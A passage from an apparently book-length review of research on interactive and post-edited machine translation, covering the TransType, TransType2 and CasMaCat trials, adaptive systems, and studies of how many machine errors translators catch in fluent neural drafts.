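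B(s) = Σ P(k | s, x, p) · [ a·(k − (l − k + 1) − R₁) − (1 − a)·R₀ ]

where the sum runs over every k from 0 to l. The probability of each k comes from the translation model. The letter a stands for the probability that the translator accepts the suggestion, and R₁ and R₀ for the average time people spend on a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it, converted into keystrokes. Accepting saves k keystrokes of typing, but it costs one keystroke to accept and one to delete each of the l − k wrong characters.

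In the researchers' example, the translator is turning "Let us return to serious matters" into *On va revenir aux choses sérieuses* and has typed *On va r*. The program considers suggesting *evenir à*, which has eight characters, the first seven of them correct. Accepting it would save seven keystrokes, cost two and take 4.2 keystrokes' worth of reading, for a net benefit of 0.8. Rejecting it would cost 0.2. The translator has about a one in four chance of accepting, so the expected benefit is

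0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05 keystrokes

This suggestion is barely worth showing. In practice the number of correct characters, k, is uncertain, so the program repeats the calculation for every possible k and weights each result by its probability.

The researchers estimated the probability of acceptance from the nine translators' logs, assuming that it depends only on 2k − l, the number of correct characters minus the number of wrong ones, which is six in the example. Translators almost never accepted a suggestion when this number was negative, and accepted more often as it rose above zero, so they were responding to quality to some extent. But the estimated chance that they would accept a suggestion that was almost entirely correct was only one in four.

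Ideally, the model would have separated the chance that a translator reads a suggestion from the chance that they accept it after reading it. Foster and colleagues considered this, but could not reliably tell from the logs which suggestions the translators had read. The same problem affects the time the model assigns to rejecting a suggestion. That time is 0.2 keystrokes, or about 0.06 seconds, which is far too short to read anything, because it averages the suggestions that people read with the many they ignored.

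In the simulations, reading time removed most of the savings. With suggestions of up to three words, a simulated translator who read instantly and accepted only helpful suggestions saved 52% of the effort. At a normal reading speed, the saving fell to 17%. It fell to 11% when the simulated translator also accepted and refused suggestions as erratically as real translators do. The best version of the predictor saved 12.6%, while the original prototype's settings produced a loss of 11.5%.

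A predictor of this kind should lead to fewer blind rejections, but the formula has no penalty for errors left in the translation. It assumes that anyone who accepts a faulty suggestion deletes every wrong character, so a fault adds only a few keystrokes. Foster and colleagues knew that translators sometimes accept incorrect suggestions, but they were trying to save time, not to measure how well translators check suggestions.

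In *TransType*, a short description of the same predictor, Foster, Langlais and Lapalme suggest displaying completions only when the translator asks for one or pauses. TransType2 later offered both options. A log of requested suggestions would be easier to interpret, because a person who asks for a suggestion will probably read it.

### TransType2

The TransType2 trials took place in the translators' own offices, where they could use their normal dictionaries and term banks. Three of the six translators worked for an agency in Madrid and three for one in Ottawa. They translated Xerox manuals into Spanish or French in five rounds of trials over the project's last 18 months. Macklovitch reports in *TransType2* that they preferred a single suggestion for the whole sentence to several short ones, because comparing alternatives took too long.

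The first three rounds were mostly for training and trying out settings. In rounds four and five, each translator worked on eight texts with suggestions on. They also translated one or two texts with suggestions off as a baseline, except one Ottawa translator, who had no baseline text in round five. The table gives the change in words per hour when suggestions were on.

| Translator | Round four | Round five, against the first baseline | Round five, against the second baseline |
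| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madrid 1 | +30% | +14% | −34% |
| Madrid 2 | +37% | +29% | −22% |
| Madrid 3 | −6% | +13% | −10% |
| Ottawa 1 | +36% | +28% | −29% |
| Ottawa 2 | +42% | −21% | −21% |
| Ottawa 3 | +55% | no baseline | no baseline |

The average gain in round four was 32%. The researchers then discovered that 41% of the test sentences also appeared word for word in the system's training material. This overlap arose because printer manuals repeat sentences, not because anyone had mixed up the files. The system's suggestions for the repeated sentences were excellent, and without those sentences the average gain was 20%.

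Even the 20% may be too high, because the translators did the baseline text near the start of the round and seemed to get faster over the ten days. For round five, the researchers removed the overlap and added a second baseline near the end. The translators averaged 1,346 words per hour on the second baseline, compared with 928 on the first and 996 with suggestions, so the benefit seemed to disappear.

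But the second baseline text was unusually easy. Its sentences were shorter than those in any other text in the round, and 27% of them occurred more than once. Macklovitch also argues that practice alone can't explain the translators' speed, because four of the five slowed down again on the next text. But the suggestions were back on for that text and could have slowed them down, which weakens the argument. The trial can't separate the effects of practice, an easy text and the tool.

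Macklovitch estimates an overall gain of 15–20% on text without repetitions, but says to take this figure "with a grain of salt". In their later summary of the project, Casacuberta, Civera and colleagues (2009) report a gain of almost 30% for round four with one type of system and do not mention the overlap.

After round four, the project had an independent person revise the translations. Those made with suggestions contained no more errors than the baseline translations, and all were good enough to deliver to a client. This is better evidence about quality than the Montreal trials produced, and it counts against the fear that working faster makes translators careless. It does not give a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors in the suggestions. The system had already seen 41% of the sentences, and its suggestions for those contained relatively few errors, so the round was an easy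 test of the translators' checking.

Whole-sentence suggestions also changed what an acceptance meant, because a translator could accept a sentence as a draft to edit. Macklovitch, Nguyen and Lapalme include a log in which the system offered a French translation of an instruction to close a printer's transfer station. The translator accepted the entire sentence after five seconds and began editing it about four seconds later, first capitalising a section title and then replacing *module*, the system's word for the station, with *station*, the word used in that title. The edits continued for at least 17 seconds.

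This is deferred verification, and here it worked. But without the protection of the original menu, *module* would have stayed in the manual if the translator had been called away after accepting it.

### Corrections that the system forgot

The translators' main complaint about TransType2 was that they had to keep making the same corrections. If they changed a sentence and the manual repeated it two pages later, the system offered the original suggestion again. The same happened when only a word or two recurred in a new sentence. "Why can't the system learn from my corrections?" they asked repeatedly. They told the researchers they would not use the tool unless this changed, even though it was making most of them faster.

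The reason was technical. A correction became part of the prefix, so the system's suggestions had to be consistent with it for the rest of that sentence. But the translation model did not change during the session, and the next sentence started with an empty prefix. The trace file recorded every correction (the logs for the last round alone ran to about 950,000 lines), but only the researchers used it.

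Oversight is less reliable, as well as more annoying, when the system doesn't retain corrections. Suppose a manual contains a term ten times, the system mistranslates it every time, and the translator has a 90% chance of catching each error. On average one error will get through, and the chance of catching all ten is only 35%. If the system retained the first correction, the translator would have to catch the error only once. The average number getting through would fall to about 0.1, and the chance that none get through would rise to 90%.

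These figures depend on the translator staying attentive, which is optimistic when the same correction has to be made repeatedly. They also don't account for the translator's willingness to continue. TransType2 users had complete control over each sentence but no influence over how the system translated the next one, and for these professionals that lack of influence outweighed a gain in speed.

### Systems that learn from corrections

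The Montreal laboratory began working on a remedy while TransType2 was under way. In *Adaptive Language and Translation Models for Interactive Machine Translation*, Nepveu, Lapalme and colleagues (2004) added a cache of the last few thousand words of the translation, which made the system more likely to suggest recent words and phrases. In simulations, the share of keystrokes saved rose from 9.7% to 11.6% on a text about a sniper's work, which was unlike anything in the training data. It barely changed on parliamentary debates, which were similar to the training data.

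A cache can do harm if the text in it is wrong. Nepveu and colleagues considered interactive translation especially suitable for caching because the human corrects each word before it enters the cache. This assumes, as the validated prefix does, that a translator who leaves a word alone has approved it. If the translator of the printer manual skims past *Desconecte*, an adaptive system will treat it as the preferred way to say "turn off" and offer it again. TransType2 did not retain earlier translations, so each oversight would have affected only one sentence.

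Ortiz-Martínez, García-Varea and Casacuberta (2010), in *Online Learning for Interactive Statistical Machine Translation*, went further and updated the translation model itself after every approved sentence, in less than a tenth of a second. On Xerox manuals like those in TransType2, the simulated effort of translating into French fell from 33.9 keystrokes and mouse actions per 100 characters to 27.9. They also describe "lateral effects", in which learning from one sentence spoils the translation of another, so a translator who corrects one term may cause a mistake in a sentence that the system would previously have got right.

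Tests with people have mostly used post-editing instead of prefixes. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, had 29 translation students correct German machine translations of English patents. The students used 73 keystrokes and clicks per sentence without adaptation, and about 12 fewer when the system learned from their corrections. They did not save a significant amount of time, and practice over the five days of the study sped them up far more than the adaptation did.

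*Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller test, in which three professionals used a fixed system and an adaptive one on two texts about medical equipment. The adaptive system saved 7.5 seconds per sentence on the first text and 0.7 seconds on the second. But each comparison is between one translator and the other two, so part of the difference may be personal speed. The lone translator used the adaptive system on the first text and the fixed one on the second. If that person was faster than the others by a constant amount, averaging the two results removes this effect and gives a saving of about four seconds per sentence, or roughly a tenth.

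All three professionals correctly identified the adaptive system without being told which one it was. They noticed that a correction to a product name or a grammatical structure usually carried over to the next sentence, so most of the remaining corrections were stylistic. The TransType2 translators had asked for corrections to carry over like this. The three professionals also noticed that the system sometimes "forgot" a specialised term and got it wrong, and that it occasionally produced nonexistent words, such as *absolvido*.

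*A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT* (Domingo, 2020) examined both problems with professional post-editors. The study's slides list six of them, with between one month and 22 years of experience. The adaptive system learned the specialised terms, and the post-editors worked faster. But it also produced made-up words that closely resembled the correct ones, so they were probably easy to miss. A post-editor who missed one would also teach it to the system, since these systems learn from whatever the human leaves in the finished sentence.

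## The CasMaCat trial: where translators looked

The TransType logs recorded how quickly translators moved past a suggestion, but not where they were looking. The CasMaCat project, which ran from 2011 to 2014, built a translation editor that could log eye movements as well as keystrokes. Recordings from its June 2013 field trial show translators leaving mistakes in their work because they had not noticed the system inserting them.

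### The trial in Madrid

In *Evaluating the Effects of Interactivity in a Post-Editing Workbench*, Underwood, Mesa-Lao and colleagues describe a trial with nine freelance translators who worked for Celer Soluciones, a Madrid translation agency and a partner in the project. Each translator corrected a statistical system's Spanish translations of nine English news texts of about 1,000 words. They worked in three conditions: ordinary post-editing, basic interactive prediction, and interactive prediction with optional aids, which each translator chose before starting.

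The translators did the first three texts, one in each condition, at the agency with an eye tracker running, and the other six at home without one. Four reviewers then revised the texts translated at the agency. The project set no time limit. Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014) report in *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice* that the guidelines called for publishable quality, but also for keeping as much of the machine's wording as possible and making no changes of style. This should have reduced corrections that were only a matter of taste.

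### Text that changes after the translator has read it

Each sentence began as a complete machine translation. In the interactive conditions, the system replaced everything to the right of the cursor with a new prediction after every keystroke. The new words stayed in the translation unless the translator changed them, whereas in the original TransType, a suggestion the translator didn't read was left out.

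A draft for post-editing changes only where the translator edits it, so a translator who has read a sentence once knows what is in it. With CasMaCat, a translator could read a whole sentence, correct one wrong word and move on without realising that the words after it had changed. This happened to *antes de abrir* in the printer sentence. To be safe, the translator has to reread the rest of the sentence after every correction, including the last.

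Several translators found this exasperating. In interviews that Marcos Iglesias, Pellegrino and colleagues (2013) report in *Analysis of the Second Field Trial*, one of the most common complaints was that changing a single word could alter the whole segment (usually a sentence or a heading), even when translators were only fixing a typo as they finished. The developers had tried to stop the system from rewriting segments that a translator had already corrected, but had not fully succeeded.

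Some of the optional aids made the system's activity easier to follow. One coloured words red if the system rated them as probably wrong and orange if it rated them as uncertain. Another stopped the prediction at the first low-confidence word until the translator pressed Tab to see more. That partly restores the older default, since the translator has to ask for the doubtful part of the sentence. Others highlighted the translator's edits or showed which source word matched the word under the cursor.

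### Speed and errors

| | Post-editing | Basic interactive prediction | Interactive prediction with aids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per segment | 84 seconds | 91 seconds | 109 seconds |
| New errors per segment | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Necessary corrections missed per segment | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Words changed by reviewers | 9.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% |

The times leave out pauses of more than 200 seconds, because some translators working at home had walked away for hours. Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues applied the same cut-off and got shorter averages of 73, 77 and 92 seconds, in the same order. Translators typed slightly less with basic interactive prediction, making 124 insertions and deletions per segment compared with 131 when post-editing.

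The translators' results differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Four of the nine improved consistently with the interactive versions. One of them reached 1,620 words per hour with the aids by the last group of texts, compared with 1,058 when post-editing.

The error counts can be used to estimate a catch rate, the share of necessary corrections that translators actually made, which the TransType trials could not provide. Translators made about 3.2 necessary corrections per segment in every condition. With the corrections they missed included in the total, the catch rate was 89% for both post-editing and basic interactive prediction, and 91% with the aids. Interactive prediction therefore did not make the translators noticeably worse at finding faults in the machine's text.

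Basic interactive prediction did worse than post-editing on new errors, producing about 50% more, or roughly four more in a text of average length. The error counts come from the first and last groups of texts, which contain roughly 870 segments per condition, so the averages amount to about 130 new errors with post-editing and 200 with basic interactive prediction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for this gap if every segment were independent, but only nine people translated all the segments, and one or two who coped badly with the moving text could account for much of the difference.

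The problem barely shows in the reviewers' changes. Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues put the margin of error on those percentages at about one point and conclude that quality was practically the same in all three conditions. An extra 0.08 errors per segment is about one word in 300, too small a difference for this measure to detect. Reviewers also varied widely in how much they changed, from 4.8 insertions and deletions per 100 characters for the most lenient to 12.6 for the strictest. By that measure, the texts from basic interactive prediction needed slightly less revision than the post-edited ones.

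The translators don't seem to have noticed the extra errors either. They rated their satisfaction with their own translations at an average of 3.8 out of five after post-editing and 3.9 after basic interactive prediction.

### What the eye tracker recorded

Underwood and colleagues used the gaze data to find the source of the new errors. They conclude that most of those made under basic interactive prediction clearly occurred because translators were not paying full attention to what the system supplied. For example, a translator would type something and immediately look elsewhere, without checking whether the system had inserted more text in response. Many of the translators might have recognised the mistake at once if they had looked.

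"Most" may be too strong. Translators introduced 0.15 new errors per segment when post-editing, where the system inserts nothing on its own. If they made such errors at the same rate in the interactive condition, unnoticed insertions would explain only the remaining 0.08, or about a third of the total. The proportion could have been higher in the agency sessions, the only ones with gaze data, when the tool was newest to everyone. Underwood and colleagues do not give a count that would settle this.

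They also had to discard the gaze data from two of the nine translators. One had an eye condition that distorted the readings. The other typed so poorly that he spent most of the time looking at the keyboard, which presumably made him more likely than anyone to miss an insertion. For the other seven, the average time spent looking at each text was as follows:

| Time per segment | Post-editing | Basic interactive prediction | Interactive prediction with aids |
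| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the source text | 18.0 seconds | 14.4 seconds | 16.6 seconds |
| Looking at the translation | 36.1 seconds | 41.1 seconds | 46.0 seconds |
| Share of time on the source | 33% | 26% | 26% |

With basic interactive prediction, translators spent more time looking at the translation but still missed some of what appeared in it. They were evidently looking at the wrong moment or at the wrong part of the sentence. Total reading time is therefore a poor measure of checking when the text keeps changing, because a translator can spend 41 seconds on a sentence and look away just before its final version appears.

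They also spent a fifth less time on the source text, which matters because some mistakes can't be detected without it. *Final Report on User Interface Studies, Cognitive and User Modelling* (Carl, García Martínez and colleagues, 2014) describes laboratory experiments in which 60 people compared German sentences with English translations. When a translation contained a misspelling or two words in the wrong order, people who found the error had switched between the languages less than usual. When the error was a plausible but wrong word, such as "canceled" for "interrupted", they switched as often as usual, presumably because they had to keep checking the original. If the moving text draws attention away from the source, this is the kind of error it is most likely to make translators miss. The CasMaCat trial did not sort its errors by type, so it can't confirm this.

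### Retyping what was already there

Some translators ignored the system in a less harmful way. Touch typists told the interviewers that they often didn't look at the suggestions because they expected to be faster without them. In a number of logged cases, the system had already supplied the right words and the translator typed the same words over them.

As with *Santé canada* in the TransType trial, the habit of not looking led to some unnecessary typing. But in CasMaCat, it could also leave a mistake in the translation if the translator moved on instead of typing over the inserted words.

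### Whether the aids helped

With the aids switched on, translators introduced no more new errors than in post-editing and missed slightly fewer necessary corrections. After using the basic version, six of the nine said they would rather have worked without interactive prediction, but only two said so after using the version with aids.

The limited prediction length is a plausible reason for the improvement, because less text can appear without the translator seeing it. The confidence colours may also have drawn the translators' eyes to doubtful words. But the translators chose their own combinations of aids, and the published averages do not separate the effects of each aid. Carl and colleagues later tested the matching of source and target words on its own with four professionals, who read and typed no faster with it, though it could still have helped with accuracy.

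The extra time may also explain why fewer errors remained. The translators spent 25 seconds more on each segment than in post-editing and left 0.07 fewer errors in it, counting both new errors and missed corrections. That is about six minutes of extra work for every error avoided. Spending the same extra time rereading, without any aids, might have prevented as many errors.

The quality of the machine translation limits how far these numbers apply today. The statistical system made about one mistake that needed correcting in every seven words, so translators could not have assumed its output was reliable. A better system would introduce fewer errors when it rewrote a sentence, but translators would have less reason to check each rewrite, and the low-prevalence effect suggests they would catch a smaller share of the errors. Later research on fluent drafts, including attempts to highlight likely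 errors, is more relevant to current systems.

### Interfaces that wait for an acceptance

If unnoticed insertions caused the extra errors, interactive tools that insert text only with the translator's permission should not produce them. In two studies of such tools, the translations were about as good as post-edited ones, or better.

Four years before the Madrid trial, Koehn and Haddow tested a web tool called Caitra in *Interactive Assistance to Human Translators using Statistical Machine Translation Methods*. Caitra suggested the next few words of a translation and inserted them only if the user pressed Tab. Ten students and university staff, none recruited as professional translators, each translated 194 sentences from French newspapers into English with different kinds of help. Judges who knew both languages then marked each translated sentence correct or incorrect.

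With no help, the translators took 4.4 seconds per word and the judges accepted 47% of their sentences. With predictions, they took 3.2 seconds and the judges accepted 54%. Post-editing was faster still, at 2.7 seconds, with 55% accepted. The judges were harsh, and Koehn and Haddow suspect the judges sorted each set of ten translations into a better and a worse half, so a difference of one point means nothing.

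Caitra also recorded where every character in the finished text came from. Two of the ten translators never accepted a prediction. One of them took nearly twice as long per word as when working unaided, although the texts differed in difficulty. Four others got more than 80% of their text from predictions, and this high acceptance did not come with worse work. Their average share of correct sentences rose from about 32% without help to 48% with it, while the average for the other six translators rose by only about two points. The four had mostly been weak translators to begin with, so they had more to gain from the machine, and part of their improvement may be chance.

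The translators' opinions again did not match their performance. The seven who returned a questionnaire rated post-editing the least helpful kind of assistance, at 2.9 out of five, although they had worked fastest with it.

Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, ran a larger comparison with 16 professionals translating from French into English and 16 from English into German. Their tool showed the rest of the suggested translation in grey. As in CasMaCat, the suggestion changed as the translator typed, but here it became part of the translation only when the translator typed or inserted it. Translators could insert all of the grey text with a single key, so they could still accept a whole sentence without reading it.

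Interactive work took 18.7% longer than post-editing for French–English and 22.1% longer for English–German. Professional raters, who ranked competing translations of the same sentence, significantly preferred the interactive translations for French–English but had no clear preference for English–German. Green and colleagues suggest that interaction improves quality when the machine translation is good, as it was for French.

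These results fit the idea that the unread default matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Caitra and Green's tool differed from CasMaCat in languages, users and many design details, and a preference for one translation over another doesn't show how many errors each contains. A proper test would give the same translators the same system twice, once with predictions in grey and once with predictions already inserted. CasMaCat nearly had the data for this test. *Experimental data gathered in Tasks 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5* (Carl, Mesa-Lao and colleagues, 2015) lists 16 pilot sessions in which the editor displayed the uncorrected suffix in grey, but they total barely an hour and a half of work, which is very little for comparing errors that occur once in several segments.

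### Six weeks of practice

The Madrid translators had used post-editing before but were new to interactive prediction, so inexperience may explain some of the missed insertions. They worked faster with all three methods when they switched from working at the agency to working at home, and the gap between post-editing and basic interactive prediction shrank from 6.7 seconds per segment to 4.6.

Alabau, Carl and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of longer practice in *Learning Advanced Post-editing*. Five professionals used a later version of the editor for six weeks in May and June 2014. Each corrected 24 news texts, half with interactive prediction and half without. Over the whole period, they were still about 5% slower with interactive prediction. They also typed 29% more characters with it, although they deleted fewer.

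The time translators spent typing in the interactive mode fell over the four weeks they worked at home, while post-editing did not improve. Alabau and colleagues extended both trends in a straight line from four weekly averages and estimated that interactive work would have become more efficient than post-editing between the sixth and seventh weeks. But interactive typing time rose again in the sixth week, when the translators returned to the agency and its slow connection and one of their texts was unusually difficult.

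The translators were mainly learning when to stop typing and check the system's suggestions. All five were fast typists who kept typing after the right words had appeared, and Alabau and colleagues conclude that they could benefit fully only by checking the suggestions more often. One said, "I have to retrain myself on typing". In a follow-up trial that July, three of the four translators who returned spent a smaller share of their time typing with interactive prediction than without it, while the newcomers did not.

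Looking more often should also help translators notice unwanted insertions, but the six-week results cover speed and typing, not errors. Four of the five still said they would choose to work without interaction. They found it hard to get used to a translation that kept changing while they were trying to follow the source text. The exception was the least experienced, who had no formal translation training and liked the system because it helped her find words.

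## Correcting fluent machine drafts: which errors survive

In post-editing, every word of the machine's draft that the translator leaves alone counts as accepted, whether or not the translator read it. The finished text contains the errors the translator missed, plus any the translator introduced.

Machine drafts have changed since the CasMaCat trial, which used a statistical system. Google switched to neural translation in 2016. Neural systems produce more fluent text with fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more often well-formed sentences with the wrong meaning.

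### Better drafts and better translations

Poor drafts ought to leave more errors in the final text, and there was some evidence of this in the last years of statistical machine translation. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) trained nine English–Spanish systems on different amounts of text, from 57,000 to 14.7 million sentence pairs. Nine professional translators then corrected machine translations of four news articles, each working on a similar amount of output from every system.

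After correction, 24% of the sentences from the worst system still fell below the researchers' quality threshold, compared with 11% for the best. The corrected texts contained 4.8 major errors per thousand words for the worst system and 1.7 for the best. Haste doesn't explain the difference, because the translators spent 24% more time per word on the worst drafts. But the sixth-best system's drafts ended up with the fewest major errors, and only the gap between that system and the worst one was statistically significant.

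Nearly all the major errors that survived were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations. Minor errors were split about evenly between meaning and language.

Five years later, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, ran a similar test with 13 neural systems. Fifteen professionals corrected English–Czech drafts of news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Another 17 revised the results and marked the remaining errors. The researchers found no significant relationship between a system's quality and the quality of the corrected text. The type of document seemed to matter more, as the news texts scored almost three times as badly as the lease.

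Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, also found that the best drafts did not produce the best translations. They had people correct French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. DeepL's drafts scored highest before correction, but after correction Systran's scored 89.7 out of 100 and DeepL's scored 84.5. The detailed scoring covered only 24 drafts from three systems, so this reversal could easily be chance. Still, a client who buys a slightly better system can't assume that the delivered translations will be better too.

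### Students and the vanishing easy errors

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared statistical and neural drafts more directly. In 2014, Yamada asked Japanese students of English to correct a statistical translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. He later asked a similar group to correct a neural translation of the same passage.

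| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 68% |
| Range of catch rates | 41% to 93% | 40% to 90% |

The neural draft led to a better translation, with less than half as many major errors left. But the students corrected a smaller share of its errors, and both groups corrected less than the 85% that Yamada takes as the professional standard. In his conclusion, Yamada describes the difference between the two correction rates as not significant. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so a single difficult one can move the average by several points.

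The same two sentences caused the most trouble in both experiments, while two others that had been difficult in the statistical draft were no longer a problem, so the results don't clearly show that fluent text made the students less careful. The statistical draft also contained many untranslated words and broken constructions, which are easy to spot.

Suppose a draft has 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and people correct all of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones. They correct 83% of the errors overall. If a better system removes the obvious errors, that rate falls to 50%, even though people check as well as before. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare, could lower the rate further, but Yamada's experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

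His two difficult sentences also show different ways of failing. One said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT, which the draft mistranslated as him moving to NeXT. This sentence accounted for 38% of the errors left in the neural experiment. The students edited it less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the problem.

The other sentence said that Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer, but the draft said that he had become a member. Students edited this sentence more than average, and some changed it to say that he had invested money in the film. They had noticed the problem but did not know the English expression well enough to fix it. An edit log would show a correction, although the translation was still wrong.

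### Knowing the subject

Professionals face the same difficulty when they don't know the subject well. Minder and colleagues compared how two groups corrected the same 24 drafts. One group was 16 specialists in language technology, who were encouraged to correct abstracts of their own papers. The other was four people from a translation department, including students and professors.

| | Subject specialists | Translators |
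| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the draft corrected properly | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |

The specialists changed 81% of the faulty passages and corrected 72% of them properly. The figures for the translators were 63% and 54%. Many of the surviving errors involved technical terms, such as an ordinary French word used in place of the established term. A translator outside the field may read such a sentence carefully, compare it with the English, and find nothing wrong.

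Training may also have contributed, since translators learn to make only necessary changes when post-editing. The specialists had written the papers and knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, an advantage few reviewers have. Even so, they left almost a fifth of the errors untouched. They also conveyed the content less faithfully than the translators did, and omissions were among their most frequent errors.

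### Errors that only the source reveals

A translated sentence can make sense and still be wrong. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, measured how often this happens. Three commercial systems translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian or Serbian. Researchers and students who knew both languages first read only the translations and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked whatever had the wrong meaning.

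Readers found 1,963 words with a seriously wrong meaning. When reading without the source, they had seen no problem with 30% of these words and only a minor one with another 25%. In one review, a "mummy's ghost" had become a mother's ghost. In another, "extremely uncomfortable" had become "extremely awkward".

Omissions were even harder to notice. When reading the translation alone, the readers sensed a gap in only about 12% of the places where they later found something missing. They also marked some words as seriously incomprehensible that were translated correctly. These made up about a third of the words marked this way, and were often near a real error.

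These people were marking problems rather than correcting a draft, and post-editors normally have the source text beside the translation. But the source helps only if they look at it, and a smooth sentence, unlike an awkward one, gives them no reason to.

A 2019 study by Martindale and colleagues found that neural systems produced misleadingly fluent translations more often than statistical systems did. Popović cites this study but did not compare fluent systems with clumsy ones herself. Together with Yamada's results, the Martindale finding suggests that a fluent draft contains fewer errors but that a larger share of them will escape a reader who checks only whether the text makes sense.

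### Anchoring on the draft

Translators who start from a draft also tend to produce a text closer to it than they would have written without it. This is a form of anchoring, in which a starting point influences the final judgement.

Anchoring makes it hard to tell why a translator left a word unedited. The translator who leaves *cubierta* in the draft of the printer manual may think it is the best word, may prefer *tapa* but not enough to change it, or may not have thought of *tapa* because *cubierta* was already on the screen.

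Researchers can narrow the explanation by having other translators work on the same source without a draft. Suppose 30 of 100 unaided translators write *cubierta*, while 80 of 100 keep it when it appears in the draft. About 30 of those 80 would probably have chosen it anyway, and the draft accounts for the other 50. The comparison cannot show how many of the 50 were indifferent and how many never thought of an alternative, but this hardly matters when the two words are equally good.

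How often unaided translators write *Desconecte*, the mistaken instruction to disconnect the printer, matters a great deal. If none of them do and 20 out of 100 post-editors leave it in, the draft has caused 20 errors.

For comparison, Zouhar and colleagues had one post-editor per document work without a draft and another correct an existing human translation, presented in the same way as the machine drafts. Output from one of the best systems differed from the human translations by about 60 edits per 100 words, but post-editors working from that output changed only about 32 words per 100. The two measures count edits slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to indicate that the final texts stayed much closer to the draft than an independent translation would have been.

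Staying close to a good draft did no obvious harm. Reviewers scored the errors they found by severity, and the post-edited texts from this system averaged 0.28 per sentence, compared with 0.61 for translations made without a draft. The unedited output averaged 0.83, so post-editing seems to have cut the error score by about two-thirds. However, only one post-editor worked on each version of a document, and if reviewers missed the same fluent errors as the post-editors, the texts were worse than their scores suggest.

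People's beliefs about a draft may also influence how much they change it. Post-editors had already corrected most of the texts the reviewers received, but the researchers slipped in the same system's unedited output. The reviewers changed this output much less than the post-editors had, although they gave it the worst error score of any text. On a similarity scale where 1 means no changes, the reviewers' versions scored 0.92 against the original output, compared with 0.80 for the post-editors' versions.

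The reviewers were instructed to fix only true errors, which could explain the lighter editing. But they changed the unedited human translation slightly more than the post-editors had, so they were not simply reluctant to edit. They may have trusted the machine text more because they assumed someone had already checked it.

### Marking the likely errors

If translators miss errors because nothing draws attention to them, software could mark the suspicious words, as CasMaCat's optional colours did. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with planted errors.

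Twenty-four professionals corrected neural translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts, half working in Italian and half in Dutch. One group in each language saw unmarked drafts. The other groups saw possible errors marked, based on one of three sources: edits that at least two of three other professionals had made to the same text, the translation model's own uncertainty, or a separate model trained to detect errors. The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and a missing negation. They also had other translators count the remaining errors of every kind in a sample of 148 passages.

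| Source of the marks | Planted errors caught | Text edited, Italian | Major errors left, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Major errors left, Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No marks | 44% | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Other translators' edits | 63% | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| Model's uncertainty | 60% | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |
| Error detector | 60% | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |

Without marks, the professionals caught fewer than half of the planted errors. The marks raised the catch rate by 16 to 19 percentage points. But each percentage comes from six translators who all saw the same 13 errors, so it could easily be wrong by ten points.

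The marks based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators still left 40% of those errors in the text. One English abstract reported no significant differences, while the altered draft reported that there were some. Three of the six translators without marks corrected this, compared with two of the six who saw the uncertainty marks.

It is less clear whether marking some errors made translators catch fewer of the unmarked ones. The error detector marked six of the planted errors in both languages and missed three in both. Translators caught the six 61% of the time without marks and 78% of the time with them. For the three that the detector missed, the rates were about the same, at 39% and 36%. But one of those three was a piece of added text, which all six translators without marks corrected, compared with only three of the six who had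 the detector's marks. This difference would fit with marks drawing attention away from the rest of the text, though a single error is very weak evidence.

On social media posts, Dutch translators using the error detector edited 8% of the text it left unmarked, while those who saw no marks edited 17% of the same text. The Italians showed the opposite pattern, editing 18% with the detector and 6% without marks. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may be involved, since the contrast between the languages was consistent across translators. But only three people per language worked without marks, so the pattern could have arisen because the three Dutch translators happened to edit a lot and the three Italians very little.

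Most of the translators did not think the marks had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the marks "more of an eye distraction". As in the TransType trials, users misjudged the tool's effect, but this time they underestimated it.

How demanding the work feels is an equally poor measure of how many errors people catch. Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *TRANSLATIONCORRECT* that 12 volunteers found annotating translations less demanding when software suggested possible errors than when they used a spreadsheet. The researchers did not measure how many errors the volunteers caught, and the work would also feel easier to someone who had stopped looking beyond the suggestions.

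### Changing more without checking better

A translator can edit heavily, and so appear attentive, yet leave many major errors. In the Italian results in *QE4PE*, the translators who saw the uncertainty marks edited more than twice as much text as those who saw none, but left 42 major errors instead of 19. Those guided by other professionals' edits changed about the same amount of text and left only six. Each group had three translators, so individual ability could explain much of the difference, but the amount of editing did not predict how many major errors remained.

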